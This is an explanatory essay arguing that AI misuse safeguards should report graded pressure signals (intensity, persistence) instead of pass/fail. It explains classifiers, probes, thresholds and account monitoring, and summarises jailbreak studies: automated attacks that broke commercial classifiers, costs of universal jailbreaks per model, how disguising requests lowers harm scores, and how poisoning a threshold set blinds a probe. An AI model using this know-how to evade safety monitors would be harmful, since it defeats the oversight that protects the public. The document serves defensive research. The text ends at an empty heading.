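# Should AI safeguards report how hard they are being pushed, not just pass or fail?

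## What a pass-or-fail safeguard reports and what it leaves out

Companies that run AI models for the public use safeguards to keep people from doing harm with them, such as planning a cyberattack or building a weapon. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, capping how much anyone can send, and monitoring accounts over weeks. Some people try to get around them with jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many requests, so it worries developers more than one that works only once.

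Most safeguards either allow a request or block it. That result reveals very little about the sender, who may have asked one clumsy question or may be on a thousandth attempt. A pressure signal would add this information by reporting, on a graded scale, how intensely and persistently someone is trying to get past a safeguard. Providers already compute much of the data needed for such a signal, but a good deal of it never reaches the people who might use it.

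### The safeguards a request meets

The first check is a rate limit, which counts how much a customer sends, regardless of what it means. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, gives misuse and capacity as the reasons for having one. Anthropic counts requests and tokens (the fragments of words that a model takes in and puts out) per minute for each customer organisation. An organisation that exceeds a limit gets a 429 error naming that limit. The lowest standard cap for the Claude Fable 5.2 model is 4,000 requests a minute, so a person typing variations on a forbidden question by hand will never come near it.

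An input filter checks content, usually with a classifier, a model trained to sort text or images into categories. OpenAI offers one to developers for free. According to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, the developer gets a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, plus a single overall flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only violence is flagged.

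A request that clears the filter reaches the model, which may decline it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, treat the model's safety training as one brittle layer of defence and external monitors as a second. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals as standard text responses, so they come with no score, nor even a reliable pass-or-fail signal. Anyone who wants to count them has to read the replies or have another model read them.

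An output classifier can check a model's answer as the model writes it. An exchange classifier also reads the question, which makes a disguised answer easier to recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the exchange classifier Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers from inside the model, scores every exchange as the answer appears. If that score exceeds a first threshold, a second classifier that uses more compute also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the second classifier, and stops the answer if the combined score is high enough.

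When a classifier stops an answer in this way, the developer whose product sent the request gets a stop reason of "refusal", a policy category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation, but no score. Anthropic warns that these refusals arrive as successful responses, so a business that watches only its error rate will miss them.

The slowest safeguard is the account monitor, which works on a history of requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes one for models OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity. If suspicious activity passes set thresholds, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily while it reviews the activity. The suspension can apply to a whole organisation unless the business sends a safety identifier, a stable code attached to each request that lets the provider tell the business's end users apart.

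Stateful safeguards, such as rate limits and account monitors, keep a record of earlier requests and use it in later decisions. A stateless safeguard judges each request or conversation alone and keeps nothing afterwards. A stateless classifier, for example, takes only the current request and returns 0 to allow it or 1 to block it. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety classifiers now in use as primarily stateless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor that scores one session at a time cannot catch misuse visible only across many sessions.

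### How a score becomes one bit

Most of these mechanisms, though different, share a last step. Pramod and colleagues describe it for a monitor, which produces a suspicion score σ<sub>t</sub> at each point t that it checks and raises a flag when σ<sub>t</sub> ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold the operator chose. A classifier computes the score before it decides, and people usually read it as the likelihood that a request breaks the rules. The threshold turns the score into an action. If θ is 0.50, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both lead to a block, and scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both lead to permission.

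A server has to either answer a request or not, so someone has to set a threshold. Where they set it depends on more than how dangerous the request is. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Pramod and colleagues tie the choice to how many false alarms (flags raised on people who were not attacking) human reviewers can get through. A request that scores just under the threshold is therefore not necessarily harmless. It may have passed only because blocking at that level would have stopped more ordinary users than the provider was willing to stop.

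A pass-or-fail record can leave out most of the exchanges that a safeguard flags for a closer look. In December 2025 Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in shadow on real traffic, scoring live exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal. A log of refusals would therefore include only about one in every 110 exchanges that got a second look. Most of those 110 were presumably harmless, since the designers made the first stage oversuspicious on purpose.

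Whether customers see the scores varies by product, even within one company. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Gemini models on its cloud platform, shows a sample blocked response with scores of 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. On that platform, the filters are off by default for recent models, and customers who leave them off get neither blocking nor scores. Another setting, available only to some customers, returns the scores without blocking anything. Google's *Safety settings*, written for developers who use the Gemini API directly, shows a blocked request as an error with a short code such as "safety" or "jailbreak", but no number.

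Guard models check a conversation against a written policy and answer "safe" or "unsafe". That answer leaves out the probability the model assigned to "unsafe", which Pramod and colleagues use as a score.

### Intensity, persistence and severity

The safeguard scores that people see mostly measure the content of a single request. Pressure is the effort behind the request, which can show in one attempt or across many.

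Intensity is how much effort or skill a single attempt shows. Someone who hides a forbidden question in a long, otherwise ordinary document has made an intense attempt, even if they never try again. Persistence is how often and for how long someone keeps trying. A person who asks the same plain question every evening for a month, changing a word or two, is persistent but shows little skill.

Severity, meaning how much harm would follow if the model answered, is separate from both the pass-or-fail result and the pressure on the safeguard. A teenager may spend a weekend on elaborate tricks to make a chatbot swear, which is a lot of pressure for almost no harm. A single simple question about making a nerve agent puts little pressure on the safeguard, but answering it could do great harm. Providers have reason to care about both pressure and severity, but a record that combines them will lead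 reviewers to focus on harmless cases like the teenager's.

Severity is also distinct from the score. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A classifier may score the first as more likely to be unsafe, though a reader may find the second more severe. Google's cloud filters report the score and severity separately, and neither indicates who sent the sentence or how many times.

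Two existing systems come closer to measuring pressure. The Gemini API has an adjustable filter category for prompts designed to get past the filters, and a high probability in that category is somewhat related to intensity. It is an awkward proxy because a crude, obvious attempt could score higher than a subtle one. In its abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. Microsoft also weighs signs of intent, so recurring jailbreak attempts make a high score more likely. The score therefore reflects persistence but combines it with severity. A middling score could come from someone who keeps fishing for mild insults or from someone who asked for one very dangerous thing, and a reviewer would want to treat those people differently.

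### Two accounts with three blocks each

Two hypothetical user accounts illustrate the loss of information. Both are on a service whose filter blocks any request that scores 0.50 or more.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 400 in 30 days | 43 in one hour |
| Scores of the blocked requests | 0.55, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.91, 0.74, 0.55 |
| Timing and subject of the blocks | ten days apart, three different subjects | the first three requests, one subject |
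| Scores of the requests that passed | 397 at about 0.05 | 40 rewordings at 0.45 |
| Entries in a log of blocks | 3 | 3 |

Account A looks like a regular user who occasionally crosses the line or is misjudged by the filter. Account B starts far above the line, comes down to it in three steps, and then stays just below it for forty requests. A log of blocks has three entries for each account. The rate limit adds no information, since 43 requests an hour is less than one a minute.

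The pattern in account B does not prove an attack. A nurse who rewords a refused question about a fatal dose until the filter accepts it could leave much the same pattern, and so could a developer testing the filter. A pass at 0.45 also does not mean that the model gave any harmful help, because the model may have refused on its own, or the new wording may have asked for something harmless. But the scores and times give a reason to look at B before A, which the three log entries do not, and a simple sum over them can express that reason as a number.

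### Who could receive the signal

A safeguard could report most directly to the user, who today usually learns only that a request failed. Sabolić and colleagues assume the same of their attacker, who gets one bit of information per request: blocked or not. Any detail a provider adds to the message for honest users also reaches attackers.

The business that built the product may know its customers by name and can warn them or close their accounts, but it depends on the provider for any information beyond its own records. Microsoft has gone furthest in supplying such information. As of July 2025, it offered a dashboard that listed potentially abusive end users, each with an "abuse score" between 0 and 1, the recent trend in that score, and counts of abusive requests by category. To get it, the business had to send a code for each user and supply its own database for the results. Microsoft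 advised customers to check the list against other evidence before they throttled or suspended anyone.

The provider's safety staff are better placed to compare accounts because they can see traffic from many businesses. They can do this only if the provider has kept the scores and can tell end users apart. Where a business sends safety identifiers, OpenAI suspends an individual user only after human review and warnings.

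Outside bodies are the readers furthest from the safeguard. In an overview of its safety work, OpenAI (2025) lists organisations it works with, including the European Union's AI Office, the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and NCMEC, the American centre for missing and exploited children. It also lists public reports on enforcement and threats. A regulator would have little use for a running score on every account, and more use for totals or the record of one serious case.

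The large providers see more than passes and failures. OpenAI tells developers to treat moderation scores as signals for logging, human review and stepping in with particular accounts, not as an automatic decision to block. Microsoft scores users, and OpenAI acts on suspicious activity that builds up. The dispute is therefore narrower than "pass or fail" suggests. It is about what providers record, in particular whether they keep the scores of requests that passed, which of these recipients sees the record, and what should follow when the pressure rises. Keeping account B's forty near misses helps only if somebody looks at them, and a provider that keeps them will hold the same kind of record on account A.

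## How repeated attempts change the odds of getting through

Account B in the earlier example sent 43 requests in an hour. How much that should worry a provider depends on the chance that a single request gets through and on how quickly the odds of getting through grow with repeated attempts.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Let p be the chance that one attempt gets past a safeguard. Suppose that p never changes and that no attempt affects the next. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

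P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts has a p of 0.1%, which gives these odds:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Account B's 43 requests would have a 4.2% chance. An attacker would need 693 attempts for even odds.

If each of n attempts has a probability p of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is close to n × p when that product is small, so halving the number of attempts helps about as much as halving p. Making a classifier ten times harder to fool may take months of research, but a provider can limit attempts with a counter and a rule. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, cutting someone off after 100 attempts instead of 1,000 lowers their chance of getting through from 63.2% to 9.5%.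 But if 1,000 people try once each, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63.2%, and no single account will show repeated attempts.

### Where the formula misleads

Some requests may never succeed, however often someone sends them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, with no tricks added, to Llama 2-7B, a small, older model. None worked when the model answered each request once. When it answered each one 100 times, half produced at least one harmful answer, according to an automated judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The figure was 100% under a cruder check that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand.

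If all 50 requests had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, a 50% success rate after 100 tries would imply a p of about 0.7%, and 99.9% of the requests would succeed within 1,000 tries. But the model may always refuse some of the 25 requests that failed 100 times. In that case, the success rate would level off and more tries would stop helping the attacker.

Simply repeating a request helps even less with current models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards by the research non-profit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) sent each model 360 dangerous requests in plain form, ten times each. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. Filters stopped all 3,600 requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model wrote anything. Repeating a blocked request cannot get it past a filter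 that always returns the same result for the same text.

Attackers who change their wording and watch the results can learn from a failure and raise p for the next attempt. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once they applied a technique that worked. At a fixed 0.3%, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of getting through. Someone who has found or read about the technique will usually need one. So p depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the safeguard, and a provider cannot work it out from past refusals alone.

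### An automated attack on two leading classifiers

The main evidence on what a persistent attacker can achieve comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests safeguards by trying to break them. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., February 2026) describes an automated attack that learned from each query only whether the classifier had flagged it. The attack did not need the classifier's scores, which providers often hide from users so that attackers cannot use them to refine their attempts.

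The automated attack produced universal jailbreaks for both of its targets. The first target was Constitutional Classifiers, the Anthropic system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse. In an earlier public challenge with up to $15,000 on offer, people had attacked a version of this system for about 3,700 hours, over more than 300,000 chat interactions, and found only one fully universal jailbreak. The second target was the classifier that checked inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5.

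| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5 input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries used to develop the jailbreak | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the jailbreak | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with it | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the technical detail on a marking scheme appeared in answers to biological questions not used to develop the jailbreak. With basic extra prompting, the average for Constitutional Classifiers rose to 68% and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%. The averages leave out attempts that returned nothing, so they overstate what an attacker would get from a typical query.

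At these prices, a dollar buys at least 2,000 queries. A rate limit would not have been much of an obstacle either. Anthropic caps Claude Fable 5.2 at 4,000 requests a minute, so all 660,000 queries would take less than three hours if token limits allowed.

Bans would have been a bigger problem if Davies and colleagues had not run the attack from accounts that were exempt from them. The attack set off many flags, and the researchers expect that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. If each account lasted 1,000 queries, an attacker would need 660 accounts to complete the attack against Constitutional Classifiers, and would also have to get past any defence that groups similar queries from different accounts.

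The dollar figures also leave out the labour. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the attack, and they used a simple human-found jailbreak to get past the models' own refusals. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a shorter account of the work, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, and someone with $330 and no expertise would not have got through. Both companies have since developed countermeasures, so the results describe the safeguards the institute tested in November 2025.

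Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because the attack exploits properties that classifiers share rather than a bug that a company could patch. A defence that judges one interaction at a time may slow and complicate the attack, but the attacker still has to send hundreds of thousands of related queries, which leave a pattern that no single query shows. The researchers therefore recommend adding batch-level monitoring, which they say includes banning repeatedly flagged accounts. They did not test a batch-level monitor, so the study gives good reason to think that one would catch the attack but does not measure how often or how soon.

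### Measuring effort as well as success

Davies and colleagues also tried the attack on a much simpler classifier, which they built by prompting the small model GPT-4.1-nano. Breaking it took 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A pass-or-fail test would record all three classifiers as broken, even though the two commercial ones took more than twenty times as many queries to break.

The usual measure in such tests, the attack success rate, has the same weakness. It is the share of harmful requests on which an attack eventually works, so a success on the first try counts as much as one on the five-hundredth. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries instead.

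Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) give such figures in *TRACE* for a defence that trains a model to assess where a conversation is heading before it answers. They ran an automated attack on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with and without the defence. The formula columns in the table below use the value of p from the result after three tries to project results for more tries.

| Tries | No defence, measured | No defence, formula | With defence, measured | With defence, formula |
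|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 84.6% | 21.7% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 97.6% | 38.3% | 34.0% |

The simple formula predicts fairly well over this short range. It overestimates success by the tenth try without the defence, probably because the requests still unanswered by then are the hard ones. It slightly underestimates success with the defence, but the gap is only about five requests out of 120 and could be chance. The defence looks much better after three tries than after ten, which a single success rate would not show.

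Miah and colleagues also calculate an expected cost per jailbreak:

cost per jailbreak = average budget spent per request ÷ success rate

An attacker who makes six tries on the average request and succeeds on 30% of requests needs 20 tries per jailbreak. If each try has the same chance p of succeeding, an attacker who gives up after n tries makes (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>) ÷ p tries per request on average. Dividing this by the success rate, 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, gives 1 ÷ p tries per jailbreak. At a p of 0.1%, a jailbreak takes 1,000 tries on average, whether the attacker gives up on each request after 20 tries or after 2,000.

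Miah and colleagues rate a defence by dividing the effort an attack takes with it by the effort the attack takes without it. Across seven attacks spread over several turns or rounds, the defence multiplied the attacker's effort by between 3.1 and 122. The top figure is fragile because it rests on only two successes in 120 requests, a rate of 1.7%, down from 86.7% without the defence. One more success would have cut the multiplier to about 81. Effort is also measured in different units for different attacks (turns, attempts or rounds of rewriting), so the multipliers are a poor guide to hours or money.

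The time needed to break a system is also a useful measure. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about earlier models, Davies reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some of them. Testers still broke every system, so a pass-or-fail record would have shown no progress.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) count the calls an attack makes to a deployed model because each extra call gives the operator another chance to notice the attack. Their score discounts each success by the number of calls it took, up to a fifth for an attack that uses its whole allowance. One attack that succeeded on 60% of requests drops to 48%. They chose the size of the penalty themselves and did not test any detector.

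The real effect of detection could be far larger than a fifth. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and each failure carries a 1% chance of a ban. An attacker who keeps trying indefinitely would almost certainly succeed if there were no bans, but with them gets through only about 9% of the time. If the attacker can open ten accounts in succession, the chance rises to about 61%.

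### What a jailbreak costs on current models

Timm and colleagues put the effort in dollars. They estimate what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak, which they define as one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a field. The imagined attacker picks combinations of known tricks at random and tries each on eight requests. Combinations that work on at least half of the eight go through to a test of about a hundred, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. A cost below $500 counts as weak protection, $500 to $5,000 as moderate, and more than $5,000 as strong. In July 2026 the results were:

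| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

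An entry of "over $14,200" means that the random search found nothing in that field. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak there by this method, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the prices. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, while the table gives $206. The lower figure seems to come from a simpler method, which divides the total spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Skill also improves the odds. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations put together by an expert, 385 worked as universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

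The leaderboard also excludes attacks that adapt to a model's responses, including UK AISI's. This is why the price of breaking today's best safeguards can be listed as "over $14,200" when a jailbreak of Constitutional Classifiers is listed at $330. The first figure assumes an attacker who learns nothing from failure, and the second excludes months of expert work. A high price also doesn't mean that no jailbreak exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

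Public figures for the newest models mostly cover single attempts. The security company Gray Swan attacks models with jailbreaks and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance for chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and that chance were the same for every request, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 13% of the time against Astra and 44% of the time against Neon. The true figures could be lower if some requests never succeed, or higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

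### How much pressure a safeguard can take, and how much it is under

All of these tests measure how much pressure a safeguard can take before it fails, whereas a live signal would measure how much pressure it is under now. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. These grades would not measure current pressure either, because a provider could grade a known jailbreak without knowing whether anyone was using it.

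A provider can compare the number of related queries in its live traffic with the number that broke a safeguard in testing. Twenty thousand related queries would be most of what it took to break the GPT-4.1-nano classifier, but only 3% of what it took to break Constitutional Classifiers. This ratio is not a reliable measure of how close the safeguard is to failing, because testers know what they are looking for, record every attempt and can check whether an answer is useful. A provider has to pick the attempts out of ordinary traffic, often without knowing which accounts belong to the same attacker. The attacker may also have a method that needs far fewer queries than the one tested.

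The number of attempts can also be lowest when the danger is greatest. The UK AISI jailbreak took hundreds of thousands of queries to develop, but once finished it worked on new questions immediately. Anyone who obtained a copy could use it with a handful of requests, and a monitor that counted attempts would detect almost nothing unusual about their account.

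## What the score behind a single decision can and cannot show

When an attacker needs only a few requests, a provider has little information beyond the classifier's score for each one. That score estimates whether an exchange breaks the rules, so it can be a poor measure of how hard the sender is trying.

### One exchange through Constitutional Classifiers++

Suppose someone asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chemistry question. As the model reads the question and writes its answer, each of its layers produces activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to its next word. The probe's weighted sum of these numbers is a logit, which is another way of writing a probability p:

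logit = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher logits mean higher chances. The system keeps a running average of the logit as the answer grows, so that one odd word cannot trigger it. If the average passes the first threshold, the second classifier also produces a logit, and the system combines the two with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The second classifier is a further-trained version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

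If the probe puts the chance of harm at 90% (a logit of 2.20) and the second classifier puts it at 30% (−0.85), the weighted sum is 0.83, or about 70%. With a final threshold of 80%, the answer goes through, and a pass-or-fail record doesn't show that the two classifiers sharply disagreed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the second classifier agree less in how they rank jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers do, which suggests that each detects something the other misses.

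The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Because the second classifier runs on only a small share of the traffic, the whole system needs about a fortieth of the computing that Anthropic's earlier exchange classifier needed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that these safeguards add about 1% to the cost of running the model. The computing required is therefore a weak reason to leave any traffic unscored.

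Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on this system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got more than five of eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers of the previous generation found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but the testing does not show by how much, partly because Anthropic replaced half the questions and changed the rewards in between.

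Google uses a similar arrangement, but it rechecks only requests with uncertain scores, while Anthropic's system rechecks every request with a high score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check users' input to Gemini for requests for help with cyberattacks. A request passes if it scores below the lower of two thresholds and is flagged if it scores above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. The best version of this system sent about 8% of requests to the language model and made fewer errors than the language model did alone, though the margins of error overlap.

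The language model in Google's cascade returns a verdict without a number, so the probe's score is the only graded evidence about the most ambiguous requests. A provider that discards the score keeps only the verdict. The thresholds also reflect a policy. Kramár and colleagues counted a flag on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack when they chose a threshold for a probe working alone.

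### Whether a score of 0.7 means 70%

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often requests break the rules, so that 70% of the requests scoring 0.7 do. Cunningham and colleagues instead use "calibration" to mean setting a threshold that gives a chosen refusal rate. That works even if the scores are inaccurate as probabilities, as long as harmful exchanges tend to score higher than harmless ones.

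Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on 12 sets of examples. They grouped each model's verdicts by how confident it was, then compared the average confidence in each group with the share of verdicts that were correct:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all verdicts in the group × gap between accuracy and average confidence)

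A model's calibration error can be small even when its confidence is far from its accuracy on the less certain verdicts, which are the ones a reviewer is most likely to need help with. Suppose a model gives 1,000 verdicts. It is 95% confident in 900 of them and right in 95% of those, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It is 75% confident in the other 100 but right in only 40%, a gap of 35 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the verdicts gives a calibration error of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 35 = 3.5 points.

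The guard models did much worse than this example. The best of them at judging users' prompts, WildGuard, had an average error of 14.4 points, and most models gave the bulk of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. On jailbreak prompts WildGuard's error rose to 34.9 points, though it still sorted most of them correctly. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the problem persists. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that estimate whether a guardrail's decision was right. On unfamiliar data the best was off by about 21 points on average, though the models were still good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones.

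Calibration also depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose half the requests in a test set are harmful, and 70% of those that score 0.7 are harmful. The odds of harm at that score are 7 to 3. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in live traffic, and the requests otherwise resemble those in the test, the odds shrink to about 7 to 3,000. A score of 0.7 then means a 0.23% chance of harm, or roughly one in 430.

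To decide which exchange to review first, a provider only needs scores that rank the exchanges correctly. If it tells a reviewer "70% likely", or adds scores up over time, the scores also need to be accurate as probabilities.

### When the classifier or the traffic changes

A fixed threshold can stop working when the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. In 10 of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

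The update had shifted the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, which pushed many harmless ones over a fixed threshold. The probe could still tell the two apart about as well as before. The chance that a harmful prompt outscored a harmless one changed by less than 0.6 percentage points in every test. On a dashboard, such a shift could look like a fifteenfold rise in attacks overnight. A provider that keeps scores therefore needs to record which versions of the model and classifier produced them.

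Shire and Kim found an easy repair, which is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and move the threshold until it again flags 1% of them. The stored set then needs protection from tampering. When the researchers slipped ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the threshold rose so far that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A drifting classifier can also be wrong when its confidence score is high. In simulations for *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), small random shifts in a classifier's input raised its calibration error from 6.1 to 26.9 points, and at the largest shift only 36% of its high-confidence predictions were right. Real updates do not move scores at random, so these results show that such errors can happen but do not estimate how often.

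Scores can mislead even if the model stays the same, because customers send different kinds of requests. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for a model from the company Reflection AI and set its thresholds to flag 5% of harmless sessions in a deliberately difficult sample. At those settings, it flagged 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity requests but 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A security firm would therefore be flagged about ten times as often as a software company, even if neither had an attacker. A fair comparison would be between accounts doing similar work.

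### The numbers that moderation services already provide

Developers can already get several kinds of graded output, which are not interchangeable. OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's confidence that content belongs in a category. Its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) went further, stating that the scores now more accurately represented the probability of a policy violation and would stay more consistent in future versions. OpenAI still warns in its current guide that rules based on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model. Liu and colleagues left such commercial services out of their tests because outsiders cannot simply read the scores as probabilities.

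Microsoft grades severity instead. According to its *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, an older moderation service gave only binary classifications, while its successor has several severity levels. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* lists four levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Mozilla.ai's developer page *Azure Content Safety* describes a finer scale, from 0 to 7, for the same categories.

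| Service | What the developer receives | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | a score from 0 to 1 for each category | confidence that the content belongs in the category |
| Microsoft Foundry filters | safe, low, medium or high for each of four categories | how severe the content is |
| Azure AI Content Safety | a number from 0 to 7 for each of four categories | how severe the content is, on a finer scale |
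| Google's cloud filters for Gemini | a probability score and a severity score for each category | how likely the content is to be harmful, and separately how severe it is |
| Open guard models | "safe" or "unsafe", with a probability available to whoever runs the model | how strongly the model favoured one word over the other |
| Anthropic's classifier refusals | a policy category and an explanation | which policy applied, with no score |

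A 0.5 from OpenAI could therefore describe a borderline case of something terrible, while a "medium" from Microsoft could describe a clear case of something fairly mild. Even a high score may not mean that anything went wrong. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can set off a flag because it discusses harmful content. Someone reading only the score for the output could mistake a blocked attempt for a successful one.

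The Prompt Shields in Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* screen for attacks, as Google's adjustable jailbreak category does. Microsoft lists them separately from its harm categories.

### Harm scores and effort scores

A harm score and an effort score, which would rate how hard the sender is trying, can move in opposite directions. A blunt question about a nerve agent might score 0.99 for harm, while the same request might score 0.45 after someone spends a week disguising it.

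Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite plain requests for help with cyberattacks as stories, and checked that the stories still drew harmful answers. Their chosen probe missed 8.6% of the plain requests and 42.5% of the stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, also missed 8.6% of the plain requests, but only 20.7% of the stories. In both cases the disguise pushed many harmful requests below the threshold, so a provider that ranked senders by harm score alone would put some of the more skilful attackers near the bottom.

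However, a low harm score is not a reliable sign of an attacker's skill. The same probe missed only 2.4% of requests that used published jailbreaks, so these were easier to catch than the plain ones. Some tricks lower the harm score and others raise it, so no simple adjustment can turn it into a measure of the attacker's effort.

Harm and adversarial effort seem to leave separate traces inside a model. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a pattern for harm, then compared jailbreaks with plain harmful prompts to find a second pattern for manipulation. Plain harmful prompts activated only the first pattern, and jailbreaks activated both. A detector that looked for both patterns averaged 95% accuracy across five open models and nine kinds of attack, after seeing just 30 example jailbreaks. *Revisiting JBShield*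 (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found that the detector was not robust to attackers who adapted to it.

JBShield measures harm and manipulation but combines them into a single flag, which it raises only if both are high. A pressure signal would report the two separately. A blunt request for a weapon would then score high on harm and low on manipulation, while a jailbreak would score high on both. If the manipulation score also rises when people use tricks for harmless ends, the teenager trying to make a chatbot swear would score high on manipulation and low on harm, and a reviewer could safely leave that case for later.

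### Four signs of effort

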